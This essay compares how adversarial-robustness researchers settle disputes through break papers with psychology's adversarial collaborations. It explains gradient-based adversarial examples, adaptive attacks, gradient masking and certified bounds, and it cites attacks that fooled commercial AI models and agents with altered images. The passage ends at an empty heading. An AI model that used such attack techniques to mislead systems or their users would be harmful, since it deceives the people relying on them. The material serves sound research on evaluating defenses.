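# Why defenders and attackers rarely collaborate in adversarial robustness research

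## Robustness claims, break papers and adversarial collaborations

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied the problem intensively since 2013, mostly on programs that classify images. Some of them publish defenses, methods meant to make a model withstand such inputs, and others publish attacks that get past those defenses. The two groups read each other's work closely and sometimes correspond, but they seldom design a test together. Psychologists, who have long quarrels of their own, have a procedure for exactly that, which they call adversarial collaboration. (The shared word is a coincidence. The adversary in an "adversarial example" is whoever tampers with the input; the adversaries in an "adversarial collaboration" are the scientists.)

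### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both pictures because each pixel changes by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

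The noise looks like static, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it. For every pixel they asked which direction of change would raise the model's error (the gradient of the error with respect to the input), and then moved each pixel a fixed small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the error. Each change is negligible, but an image has many pixels and all the changes shift the model's output in the same direction. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at $\varepsilon$.

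Larger and newer models have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used existing attack methods to mislead commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with subtly altered images.

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what it may change and what resources it may use. Without limits on changes, an attacker could make a classifier stop answering "panda" by replacing the photograph with one of a gibbon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular error, such as getting a malicious program past a malware detector. Capabilities are usually defined by a maximum distance $\varepsilon$ between the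 original input and the altered input $x'$. Under the most common measure, $\ell_\infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

A white-box attacker has complete access to the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues normally assume white-box access, because security researchers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if everybody knows how it works. Cryptographers, for example, publish the algorithm and keep the key secret. Carlini and colleagues add that without a threat model, a proposed defense tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

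### Robust accuracy

With a threat model in hand it is possible to say exactly what robustness is. One standard definition is the average, over inputs and their true labels, of the worst loss $L$ that a permitted alteration can cause:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, one minus this quantity is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted alteration.

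The "max" is hard to estimate. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but random sampling is nearly useless for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure. For most models, nobody can compute the maximum exactly either, so evaluators run an attack, which searches for damaging alterations, and count the inputs for which it finds none.

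Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better search for adversarial examples can only lower it. A published score of 60% may mean that the model is robust on 60% of inputs, or that the search was poor. Nearly every dispute in the field is about which is true.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) explains why such attacks are needed, using the example of a cipher that shifts every letter forward by 13 places. The known attack shifts the letters back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but makes the cipher no more secure, because the attacker can shift back by 14 instead. Carlini counted more than 200 papers proposing defenses by 2018, and well over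 half of them held up against an attacker limited to existing algorithms.

Robust accuracy can be much lower when the attacker knows about the defense. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression, a defense that takes very little compute, on images from 60 pages of the kind an AI agent might read. Robust accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Sixty pages is a small sample, but the uncertainty ranges around the two figures do not overlap.

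Knowing about the defense doesn't guarantee a good attack, though. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defense with a built-in detector for suspicious images, and an attack that tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. An adjustable weight sets how much the attack prioritizes evasion. Robust accuracy was 39.6% with the weight at 0, fell to 27.2% at 0.1, and rose again to 34.7% at 1, apparently because putting so much weight on evasion made the attack less effective against the classifier. Only the lowest figure counts, and it is still far above the model's 0.3% without the defense. But an evaluator who had tried only a weight of 1 would have overstated the defense's robustness.

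Gradient masking is the most common way for a defense to look better than it is. Most attacks use the model's gradient to find adversarial examples. A defense that masks its gradients makes these attacks fail, but the adversarial examples still exist. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can make small changes to the pixels and keep the ones that raise the cat probability. If the classifier instead reports only its top answer, "airplane", small changes no longer affect the output, so the attacker can't tell which ones help. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats. The attacker can also train a substitute model that has a usable gradient and find adversarial examples for it, which very often fool the original classifier too.

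### What a complete claim looks like

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask defenders to make "specific, testable claims", such as that a defense achieves 90% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ distortion of up to $\varepsilon = 0.031$ when the attacker has "full white-box access". The accuracy is the figure an attack must bring down. The distortion bound, about 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256, limits how far an attacker may alter each pixel, and the last clause specifies what the attacker may know. If any of the three is missing, two honest people can run different tests and both believe they have tested the claim.

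A one-sentence robustness claim is not enough for others to test, so Athalye and colleagues also want researchers to specify every setting of the defense and, ideally, release the source code and a trained model. Only four of the defenses they studied had complete code available when they wrote. They also object to limiting the attacker's computation to, say, a few thousand steps, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

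A complete robustness claim also limits what counts as breaking a defense. Suppose researchers claim that their defense withstands changes up to a size of 1.5 by one measure of distance. In the view of Carlini and colleagues, adversarial examples that are small by a different measure do not break the defense, because the claim does not cover them, though they may be worth publishing.

### The usual course of a dispute

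A group publishes a defense with a high score. Another group, usually uninvited, studies the paper and the code, builds an adaptive attack and finds that the defense scores much lower under the same threat model. It then publishes a break paper, whose main result is that the defense does not work as claimed.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) is an early break paper. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities that a first one outputs, and on images of handwritten digits it had cut the success rate of a known attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack failed because the training had inflated the inputs to the network's last layer roughly a hundredfold, which disrupted how the attack chose pixels. After they scaled these inputs back down and made two other minor changes, the attack succeeded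 on 96.4% of images while altering under 5% of the pixels on average.

Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on a form of gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The paper described a stronger attack, covering many more of the possible random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimized over the whole range of choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The other two defenses were built on adversarial training (training the model on adversarial examples until it learns to classify them correctly). Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed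 for either, which shows that such attacks can also make a defense more credible.

The pattern has held. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) repeated the exercise on thirteen defenses. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that processes an image at several resolutions, with random noise added, and combines predictions from several of its internal layers. Within months, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) broke it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defense from its public code and confirmed that its robust accuracy against a standard package of attacks was close to the reported figure, at 62% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They then checked for masking and found that the rule for combining the layers hid the gradient.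 They replaced the rule with a plain average, found adversarial examples for that easier model, and used them on the original. With repeated sampling to cancel out the randomness and some further tuning, robust accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on the harder CIFAR-100.

Defenders and attackers do talk to each other. Athalye and colleagues thank several researchers whose defenses they broke for discussing those defenses with them. The acknowledgements in *Ensemble everything everywhere* include Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote the break, and the break paper thanks Fort, who had found a bug in the first version of the attack. This contact is evidently useful, but each side still designed its own test without the other.

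### The other procedure

In an adversarial collaboration, the disputing researchers agree on a test, and on what its results would mean, before anyone runs it. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, a University of Pennsylvania initiative that promotes the method in the social and behavioral sciences, sets out three obligations. Each side must describe the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair. Together they must design a study that both consider a fair test and that both admit beforehand could change their minds. They must also publish the results jointly, whatever the outcome. Sometimes they bring in a neutral arbiter to run the study or settle disputes within it. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presents the method as an alternative to "angry science", his term for the round of critique, reply and rejoinder in which each party attacks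 the weakest version of the other's argument and hardly anyone concedes anything.

Compared with an adversarial collaboration, the break paper looks one-sided at every stage. The defender designs a test alone and publishes. The attacker then designs a harder one, also alone, and has the great advantage of having seen the finished defense. The two never agree beforehand on what a drop from 62% to 11% would mean. Each interprets it afterwards, in a separate paper or in an exchange of comments. The defender is at most thanked in the break paper's acknowledgements, whereas an adversarial collaboration would have made them a coauthor.

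Break papers differ somewhat less from adversarial collaborations when the defender's original claim was complete. A defender who states an accuracy, a distortion bound and a level of access has specified what would refute the claim, so an attacker who keeps within those terms is running a test the defender in effect agreed to in advance. But the two sides have not agreed on the attack itself, or on what a drop in accuracy would mean for the idea behind the defense. Adversarial collaborators try to settle both points before they see any data. Why, then, does robustness research settle its disputes through break papers, when psychology has developed a way for the two sides to run the test together?

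## How adversarial collaboration works in psychology

Few adversarial collaborations have been documented. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes a search in spring 2022 for every adversarial collaboration with new data. The search yielded 18 projects, the earliest from 1988, and probably missed others that collapsed before anyone wrote them up.

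### The rules

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published eight rules for adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), having revised them after a project of their own that had not gone entirely smoothly. The rules begin by advising researchers who want to critique a paper, or run an experiment that refutes it, to consider proposing a joint study instead. If the adversaries' theories are far apart, or their laboratories work very differently, they can ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter and collect the data.

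The Adversarial Collaboration Project requires each side to state the other's position fairly, which can help reveal whether they actually disagree. Isch and colleagues think that some scientific disputes are illusions, in which two camps use the same word for different things, or measure the same thing in different ways, without checking whether they are doing so.

When the adversaries design their first study, each predicts the outcome and says how they would interpret a result that went against them. The arbiter writes this down to prevent later arguments about who promised what. If the adversaries disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.

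Both sides accept in advance that this first study will be inconclusive. Once they have seen the results, each may propose one more experiment. In the joint article, the arbiter can write the introduction, the results and whatever conclusions everyone accepts. Each adversary may add a separate discussion, within a length limit the arbiter enforces. The arbiter also controls the data. If one adversary refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and tell readers what happened.

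Researchers have since added to these rules. Many now preregister their studies, posting their predictions and planned analyses publicly before collecting data. Some use a registered report, where a journal accepts the paper based on its methods before the results exist. In large projects, neutral laboratories gather the data. Kahneman had heard that some theorists found it disconcerting to give up control over data collection.

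### Goal setting

Mellers and her two colleagues introduced their method as new. Four months later they published an *Erratum* (2001) because the psychologist Edwin Locke had written to tell them it wasn't. Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had used much the same method in 1988, and Mellers and her colleagues apologized to them.

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder toward a goal they helped set than toward one they are assigned. Erez had found that taking part clearly affected commitment and performance, while Latham had repeatedly found that it made very little difference. With Locke as mediator, they designed four experiments to find out why their results differed. The main reason was how the experimenters assigned goals. Erez's gave people only a brief instruction, while Latham's also gave a reason for the goal and encouraged people to think they could reach it.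 An assigned goal works about as well as one people helped set if it comes with an explanation, but less well if it is given curtly.

The two researchers had used the name "assigned goal" for two different treatments, so both had reported real effects and neither had to disown any data. None of the later cases was resolved as neatly.

### The Linda problem

Mellers and colleagues were arguing about how people judge an imaginary woman named Linda. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the early 1980s Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second option. This is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.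 Psychologists call it a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge resemblance instead of probability, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" caused some of the conjunction effect. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes everyone in either group, so people who read "bank tellers and active feminists" might count everyone in either group too. In Munich he had asked students, 30 for each wording, how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", which is a conjunction effect. The average for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" was only 125, so that wording produced no conjunction effect.

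Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe his own participants had misread it, and he thought "who are" practically told people the right answer. Hertwig then suggested a third wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He expected no conjunction effect with it, while Kahneman expected one. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, put the question to American students, this time about a group of 100 people like Linda. Each student saw only one wording. The average answers are below, with an asterisk marking those significantly higher than the average for bank tellers alone.

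| Wording | Experiment 1 (one other category to judge) | Experiment 2 (no other category) | Experiment 3 (five other categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| bank tellers **and** feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| bank tellers **and are** feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| bank tellers **who are** feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

Experiment 1 matched Kahneman's prediction on the disputed phrase. It also found a conjunction effect with "who are", where both men had predicted none. But when Mellers asked the same students about a second character, a rebellious dropout called James, no conjunction effect appeared with any wording.

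Each adversary then proposed one more experiment. Hertwig proposed dropping a question from the first experiment that had asked students to estimate the number of high school teachers. In Experiment 2, the effect remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman wrote that this completely surprised him. He then proposed adding several categories and having students rank them all before giving numbers, and in Experiment 3 the effect with "and are" came back.

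By the end they agreed that extra categories make people compare, and that comparing makes a conjunction effect more likely, but they still disagreed about why. Kahneman held that Experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively refuted the idea that people misread "and". In his view, someone who judges a single description slows down enough to notice what "and are" implies. He admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the data, and suggested testing it by repeating Experiment 2 with people who are mentally busy with something else. If he was right, the errors should return. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3, but he thought it explained Experiment 2 well. He also noticed that the extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 and left the estimate for "and are" almost unchanged, so an experimenter could apparently make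 the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people in four groups, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The conjunction effect appeared for Linda but again not for James, and they found no support for the ambiguity explanation. FORRT's catalog entry for the original study, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. On the question that started the dispute, though, the evidence now favors Kahneman. It took a larger study to show this, with about 260 people per group compared with the adversaries' 40 to 108, but that study used the phrase the adversaries had worked out together.

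### Working memory

Most adversarial collaborations end after one article. Nelson Cowan and colleagues (2020) described one that had continued for years among three laboratories in different countries, each with its own theory of working memory, the small amount of information people hold in mind while they use it. One group held that storing and processing information depend on largely separate systems, so someone can remember a string of letters while doing arithmetic without losing much. In Cowan's theory, working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory together with a narrow focus of attention. Two tasks have to share that attention, so doing both at once should make performance worse. One participant recalls in the lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* that the original partners invited Cowan to join as a third party because his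 assumptions also clashed with existing data.

The researchers preregistered their rival predictions, and two laboratories ran each study at the same time. In one series, people memorized letters, checked sums, and then recalled the letters. Checking sums consistently hurt their memory for the letters, but remembering the letters did little or no harm to their arithmetic. None of the theories had predicted the whole pattern.

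Cowan and colleagues, who did not claim to have converted anyone, argued that senior researchers will seldom give up a favored theory, but that their theories will grow more alike because all of them now have to explain results that everyone accepts as valid. Supporters of the separate-systems view say in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that the collaboration had many strengths, including that it made researchers study each other's models in depth. They also write that most rival accounts share core features with their own and differ largely in detail and emphasis. This may be the convergence Cowan and colleagues hoped for, though proponents of an established model might be expected to describe its competitors this way anyway.

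### Theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies it in a sudden burst, called ignition, and broadcasts it widely. The theory holds that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to this process. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters place consciousness mainly toward the back of the cortex. The mathematical core of each theory is hard to test, so the researchers tested the theories' claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain.

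Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), who included leading proponents of both theories, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed all the data. They developed their methods of analysis on a third of it and ran the tests on the rest.

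The two camps had agreed beforehand what would count as passing. One test required researchers to tell, from activity in the brain region a theory favored, both what kind of thing a person was seeing and which way it was facing. They could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain, but only about 70% of the time using those in the prefrontal cortex, and there only for a few tenths of a second. Activity at the back also consistently showed which way an image faced, while activity at the front hardly showed it at all. The results counted against the workspace theory but gave little support to integrated information theory, whose side had said in advance that the test was not critical for them.

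Each theory then did badly on a prediction its supporters cared about. Workspace theorists had predicted a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture disappeared, but the researchers generally didn't find one. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that poor instruments probably weren't the reason, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as the person saw the picture, but these areas didn't.

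The dispute began before the full paper was published. The researchers released their first results in summer 2023, and a commentary, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, concluded that if integrated information theory "did not win, its contender certainly did worse". That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly to protest press coverage that had presented it as a leading theory. The consortium declined to name a winner, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

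Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated some of this, noting that theorists can respond to unwelcome data by changing their account of where consciousness happens in the brain while keeping the mathematical core. So the two sides had agreed on what would count as a failed prediction, but not on how much of the theory to abandon if a prediction failed.

### Do people change their minds?

Kahneman thought that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters. He traced this view to an argument with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would explain within minutes why it was compatible with her theory. He joked that bad news was worth 15 extra IQ points. Then she designed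 an experiment against his theory, and when it came out as she had predicted, he did the same thing.

He did not think either of them was being dishonest. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory, and it is hard to spot the additional assumption that would let the theory survive an unfavorable result. Once they have the result, they can reason backward and find that assumption easily. They then conclude in good faith that they were wrong only about what the experiment would prove. This is why the 2001 rules require the arbiter to write down everyone's predictions and allow each side to run another experiment after seeing the first results.

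All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations produced messy results, and in each, both sides made predictions that failed. One concerned his claim that people feel more regret about things they did than about things they didn't do. Tom Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting what they didn't do. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret is wistful, not intense, and the joint study showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense too. He found such outcomes disappointing at first but later decided they were a good sign. Researchers choosing an experiment tend, without realizing it, to pick one that will support their view, whereas an adversary looks for one that will embarrass them.

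Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% said that they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave an answer that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Nobody said that the results had favored the other side. Five people complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

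These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and they were judging their own open-mindedness. Tetlock and Clark also founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project. Even so, about a third reported changing their minds, a lot more than Kahneman's experience would suggest, though most of them seem to have moderated their views rather than switched sides. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that both sides had tended to exaggerate beforehand.

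### What it costs

Kahneman and Treisman gave two talks on their experiments within the year but took another eight years to publish. Kahneman's later work with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted, took six or seven years and involved no experiments. They eventually agreed on three conditions under which people can trust an expert's intuition, but still differed in how much they liked such intuition. Colleagues on both sides had objected to their working together.

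Most of the people who replied to Isch and colleagues also found an adversarial collaboration harder than an ordinary project. The work comes early, in long discussions about methods, and some of it makes peer review quicker later. Asked about open conflict, respondents most often said there had been none, perhaps because of the arbiters, some of whom had at times moved the adversaries into separate email threads and negotiated with each side alone. Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would do it again, although nine of those would be selective about the circumstances. Most rated the result above their other work, and nobody rated it lower.

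### The case for it, and the doubts

Advocates think that other reforms cannot fix the main problem in behavioral science. Psychologists study abstract things such as prejudice or self-control, so each has to choose something measurable to stand in for them, called an operational definition. *Keep your enemies close*, an article that argues for wider use of adversarial collaboration, warns that researchers can choose a definition that protects their theory from ever failing. It adds that open-science rules do little to stop this. Researchers can preregister a test rigged in their favor as easily as a fair one, but an adversary who has to sign the paper will object. One arbiter described to Isch and colleagues how the choices each team would have made alone would have led to confident and contradictory results.

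Both theories usually survive an adversarial collaboration, so it is unclear what the extra years of work achieve. Advocates reply that the theories do change. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity is only one of several causes of the conjunction effect, and Kahneman conceded that people stop judging by resemblance under some conditions. Cowan and colleagues say much the same about working memory. This partly answers the objection, but almost all the evidence that disagreement has narrowed comes from the participants, who have good reason to feel that the work was worthwhile.

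Kahneman also argued that the adversaries' opinions matter less than everyone else's. When a theory runs into trouble, its supporters can refine it or just defend it, and other scientists eventually notice which they are doing. His example was behavioral priming, the claim that subtle cues change how people act, such as that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. Its leading researchers conceded nothing after others failed to reproduce their results, but no sensible graduate student would now stake a career on it. The example is awkward for his case for adversarial collaboration, because critics discredited priming by running replications, and many of them disliked his suggestion that every replication should be an adversarial collaboration.

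The psychologist Lee Jussim has taken part in several adversarial collaborations and recommends them, but he also defends ordinary critiques. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an exchange with Clark and Ferguson, he argues that the best way to correct the record is to do so directly. Some mistakes lie in how a paper defines its terms or in what it infers from its data, and no new experiment would expose them. Christopher Ferguson worries that researchers who have spent years trying to destroy each other's reputations will not want to spend several more working together. In his experience, the method works best between people who like each other and are curious about who is right. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who privately doubt their own theory are the least likely to sign up, which would leave the weakest theories untested.

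### Spread beyond psychology

The method has spread to other fields, although it is still rare. The projects that Isch and colleagues found include economists testing rival accounts of loss aversion, and a skeptic and a proponent of parapsychology working together. According to Kahneman, the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five large collaborations about consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to extend the human study to monkeys and mice, again with supporters of both theories as coauthors. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* discusses using the method in bioethics. In late 2025, *Teams of Rivals* in American Scientist still argued that more researchers should adopt it, and blamed a reward system that favors novelty and gives people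 little reason to publish null results or check old ones.

### Where the method helps

Isch and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration for selected disputes, not as a replacement for ordinary science. The cases suggest which disputes those are.

Adversarial collaboration helps when the evidence is noisy. The average answers about Linda came from groups of about 40 to 108 students and moved by several points when the experimenters changed what else was on the page. Either side could have dismissed such a result as a fluke or blamed the procedure, but this was much harder after helping to design the study. Collaboration also helps when researchers can reasonably measure the same thing in different ways. Latham and Erez could have kept publishing correct but contradictory results for decades, because neither had reason to suspect that the other's "assigned goal" was a different treatment.

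Each adversary also needs a theory. Hertwig and Kahneman both had to predict what would happen with "and are", and each risked being wrong. A critic who only says that a theory is wrong makes no prediction that could fail, so the exchange of embarrassing experiments that Kahneman valued can only go one way. And if one clear result would refute a claim no matter who obtained it, the critic has little need for an arbiter or the other side's consent.

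## Why one counterexample can settle a robustness dispute

A defender who calls a model robust on an image is claiming that no permitted alteration of that image fools the model. A single permitted alteration that fools it refutes that claim, whoever finds it, and anyone who has the model can check the result by running it on the altered image.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Take a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and let $\mathcal{G}(x_i)$ be the set of all permitted alterations of $x_i$, including no alteration at all. The robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ on this test set is

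$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in \mathcal{G}(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image adds to the score only if the classifier is right on every permitted alteration. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the condition for one image as a "for all" statement: for all $x'$ in $\mathcal{G}(x)$, the classifier's answer is the true label. One exception is enough to disprove such a statement.

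Accuracy under an attack, which picks only one alteration for each image, is an upper bound on this figure. A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration of a particular image changes the answer, so the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}$$

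Ordinary accuracy is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, since an attacker may leave the image alone. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) therefore starts with the range between certified and ordinary accuracy, and uses an attack to lower the top of that range. More attacks can only lower it further, as long as evaluators keep the worst result for each image across all attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring image by image for this reason.

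Occasionally the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks meets the lower bound from proofs. Tjeng and colleagues studied networks built from units that either pass on their input or output zero. They used linear inequalities to describe when a permitted alteration would make a wrong label win, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could switch on or off. A solver then either finds such an alteration or proves that none exists. The search is feasible because many units stay on, or stay off, throughout the permitted range and need no variable. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Its robust accuracy was therefore exactly 95.62%, and no future attack within that limit can change the figure.

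### A worked example

Suppose a defender's own attack fools a model on 3,800 of 10,000 test images when no pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 256, so the defender reports a robust accuracy of 62%. An attacker then supplies an altered version of each image. A third person compares each version with its original to confirm that no pixel has changed by more than 8 steps, runs them all through the model, and counts 5,700 wrong answers. The model's robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 43%.

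The person counting doesn't need to know how or why the attacker made the files. The count is the same whether the attacker had a brilliant idea, rented a thousand processors for a month, or wanted to embarrass a rival. Combining the attacker's results with the defender's may lower the bound further without a new attack. If 200 of the 3,800 images that the defender's attack broke are missing from the attacker's 5,700, the combined total is 5,900 and the bound drops to 41%. A weaker attacker who fooled the model on only 3,000 images would have established a bound of 70%, which neither contradicts nor supports the defender's 62%.

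The result is exact for these 10,000 images. If the defender's claim was about images of this kind in general, sampling adds a standard error of about half a percentage point, far smaller than the 19-point gap.

Psychologists rarely get a result that others can check so easily. Even a well-run experiment with 80% power misses a real effect of the expected size one time in five. If it finds nothing, the theorist who predicted the effect can say this was one of those misses and reasonably ask for another experiment. Two independent experiments would both miss a real effect only 4% of the time, but the theorist could still question the wording or the choice of participants. Such objections are sometimes right, because the conjunction effect for Linda appeared or disappeared depending on the other categories on the page. Agreeing on the test beforehand rules out some of these objections. Even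 without such an agreement, a defender shown 5,700 misclassified files has far less to object to.

The case for refuting a defense without the defender's help rests on three premises:

1. The claim covers every alteration that the threat model permits.
2. Anyone with the model can check that an alteration is permitted and that the model gets it wrong.
3. The defender's consent would not change the outcome of that check.

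If all three hold, the attacker needs neither a joint study nor an arbiter. Each can fail, though.

### Claims limited to named attacks

Some defenders report only how their method does against particular attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced defensive distillation and showed that it stopped one attack almost completely. The following year Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Then Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed three new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks. Read literally, the earlier results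 still hold, because the older attacks still fail.

A claim this narrow is of little use to anyone relying on the defense, because a real attacker can choose another method. The old attack failed because distillation shrank the gradients the attack used by a factor of $10^{30}$. Papernot and colleagues had measured this effect and offered it as the explanation for their gains, but in hindsight it was gradient masking.

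The scope of a defender's claim is sometimes unclear. The high-level guided denoiser, for example, cleans up an image before the classifier sees it. It won a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attackers who did not know which defense they faced. Its designers also reported what they called a white-box test, in which they made adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and then ran them through the defended one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated this test and measured 75% accuracy. When they attacked the denoiser and classifier together as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. This refuted the white-box claim but not the competition result, which concerned attackers without access to the model.

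### Checking the counterexample

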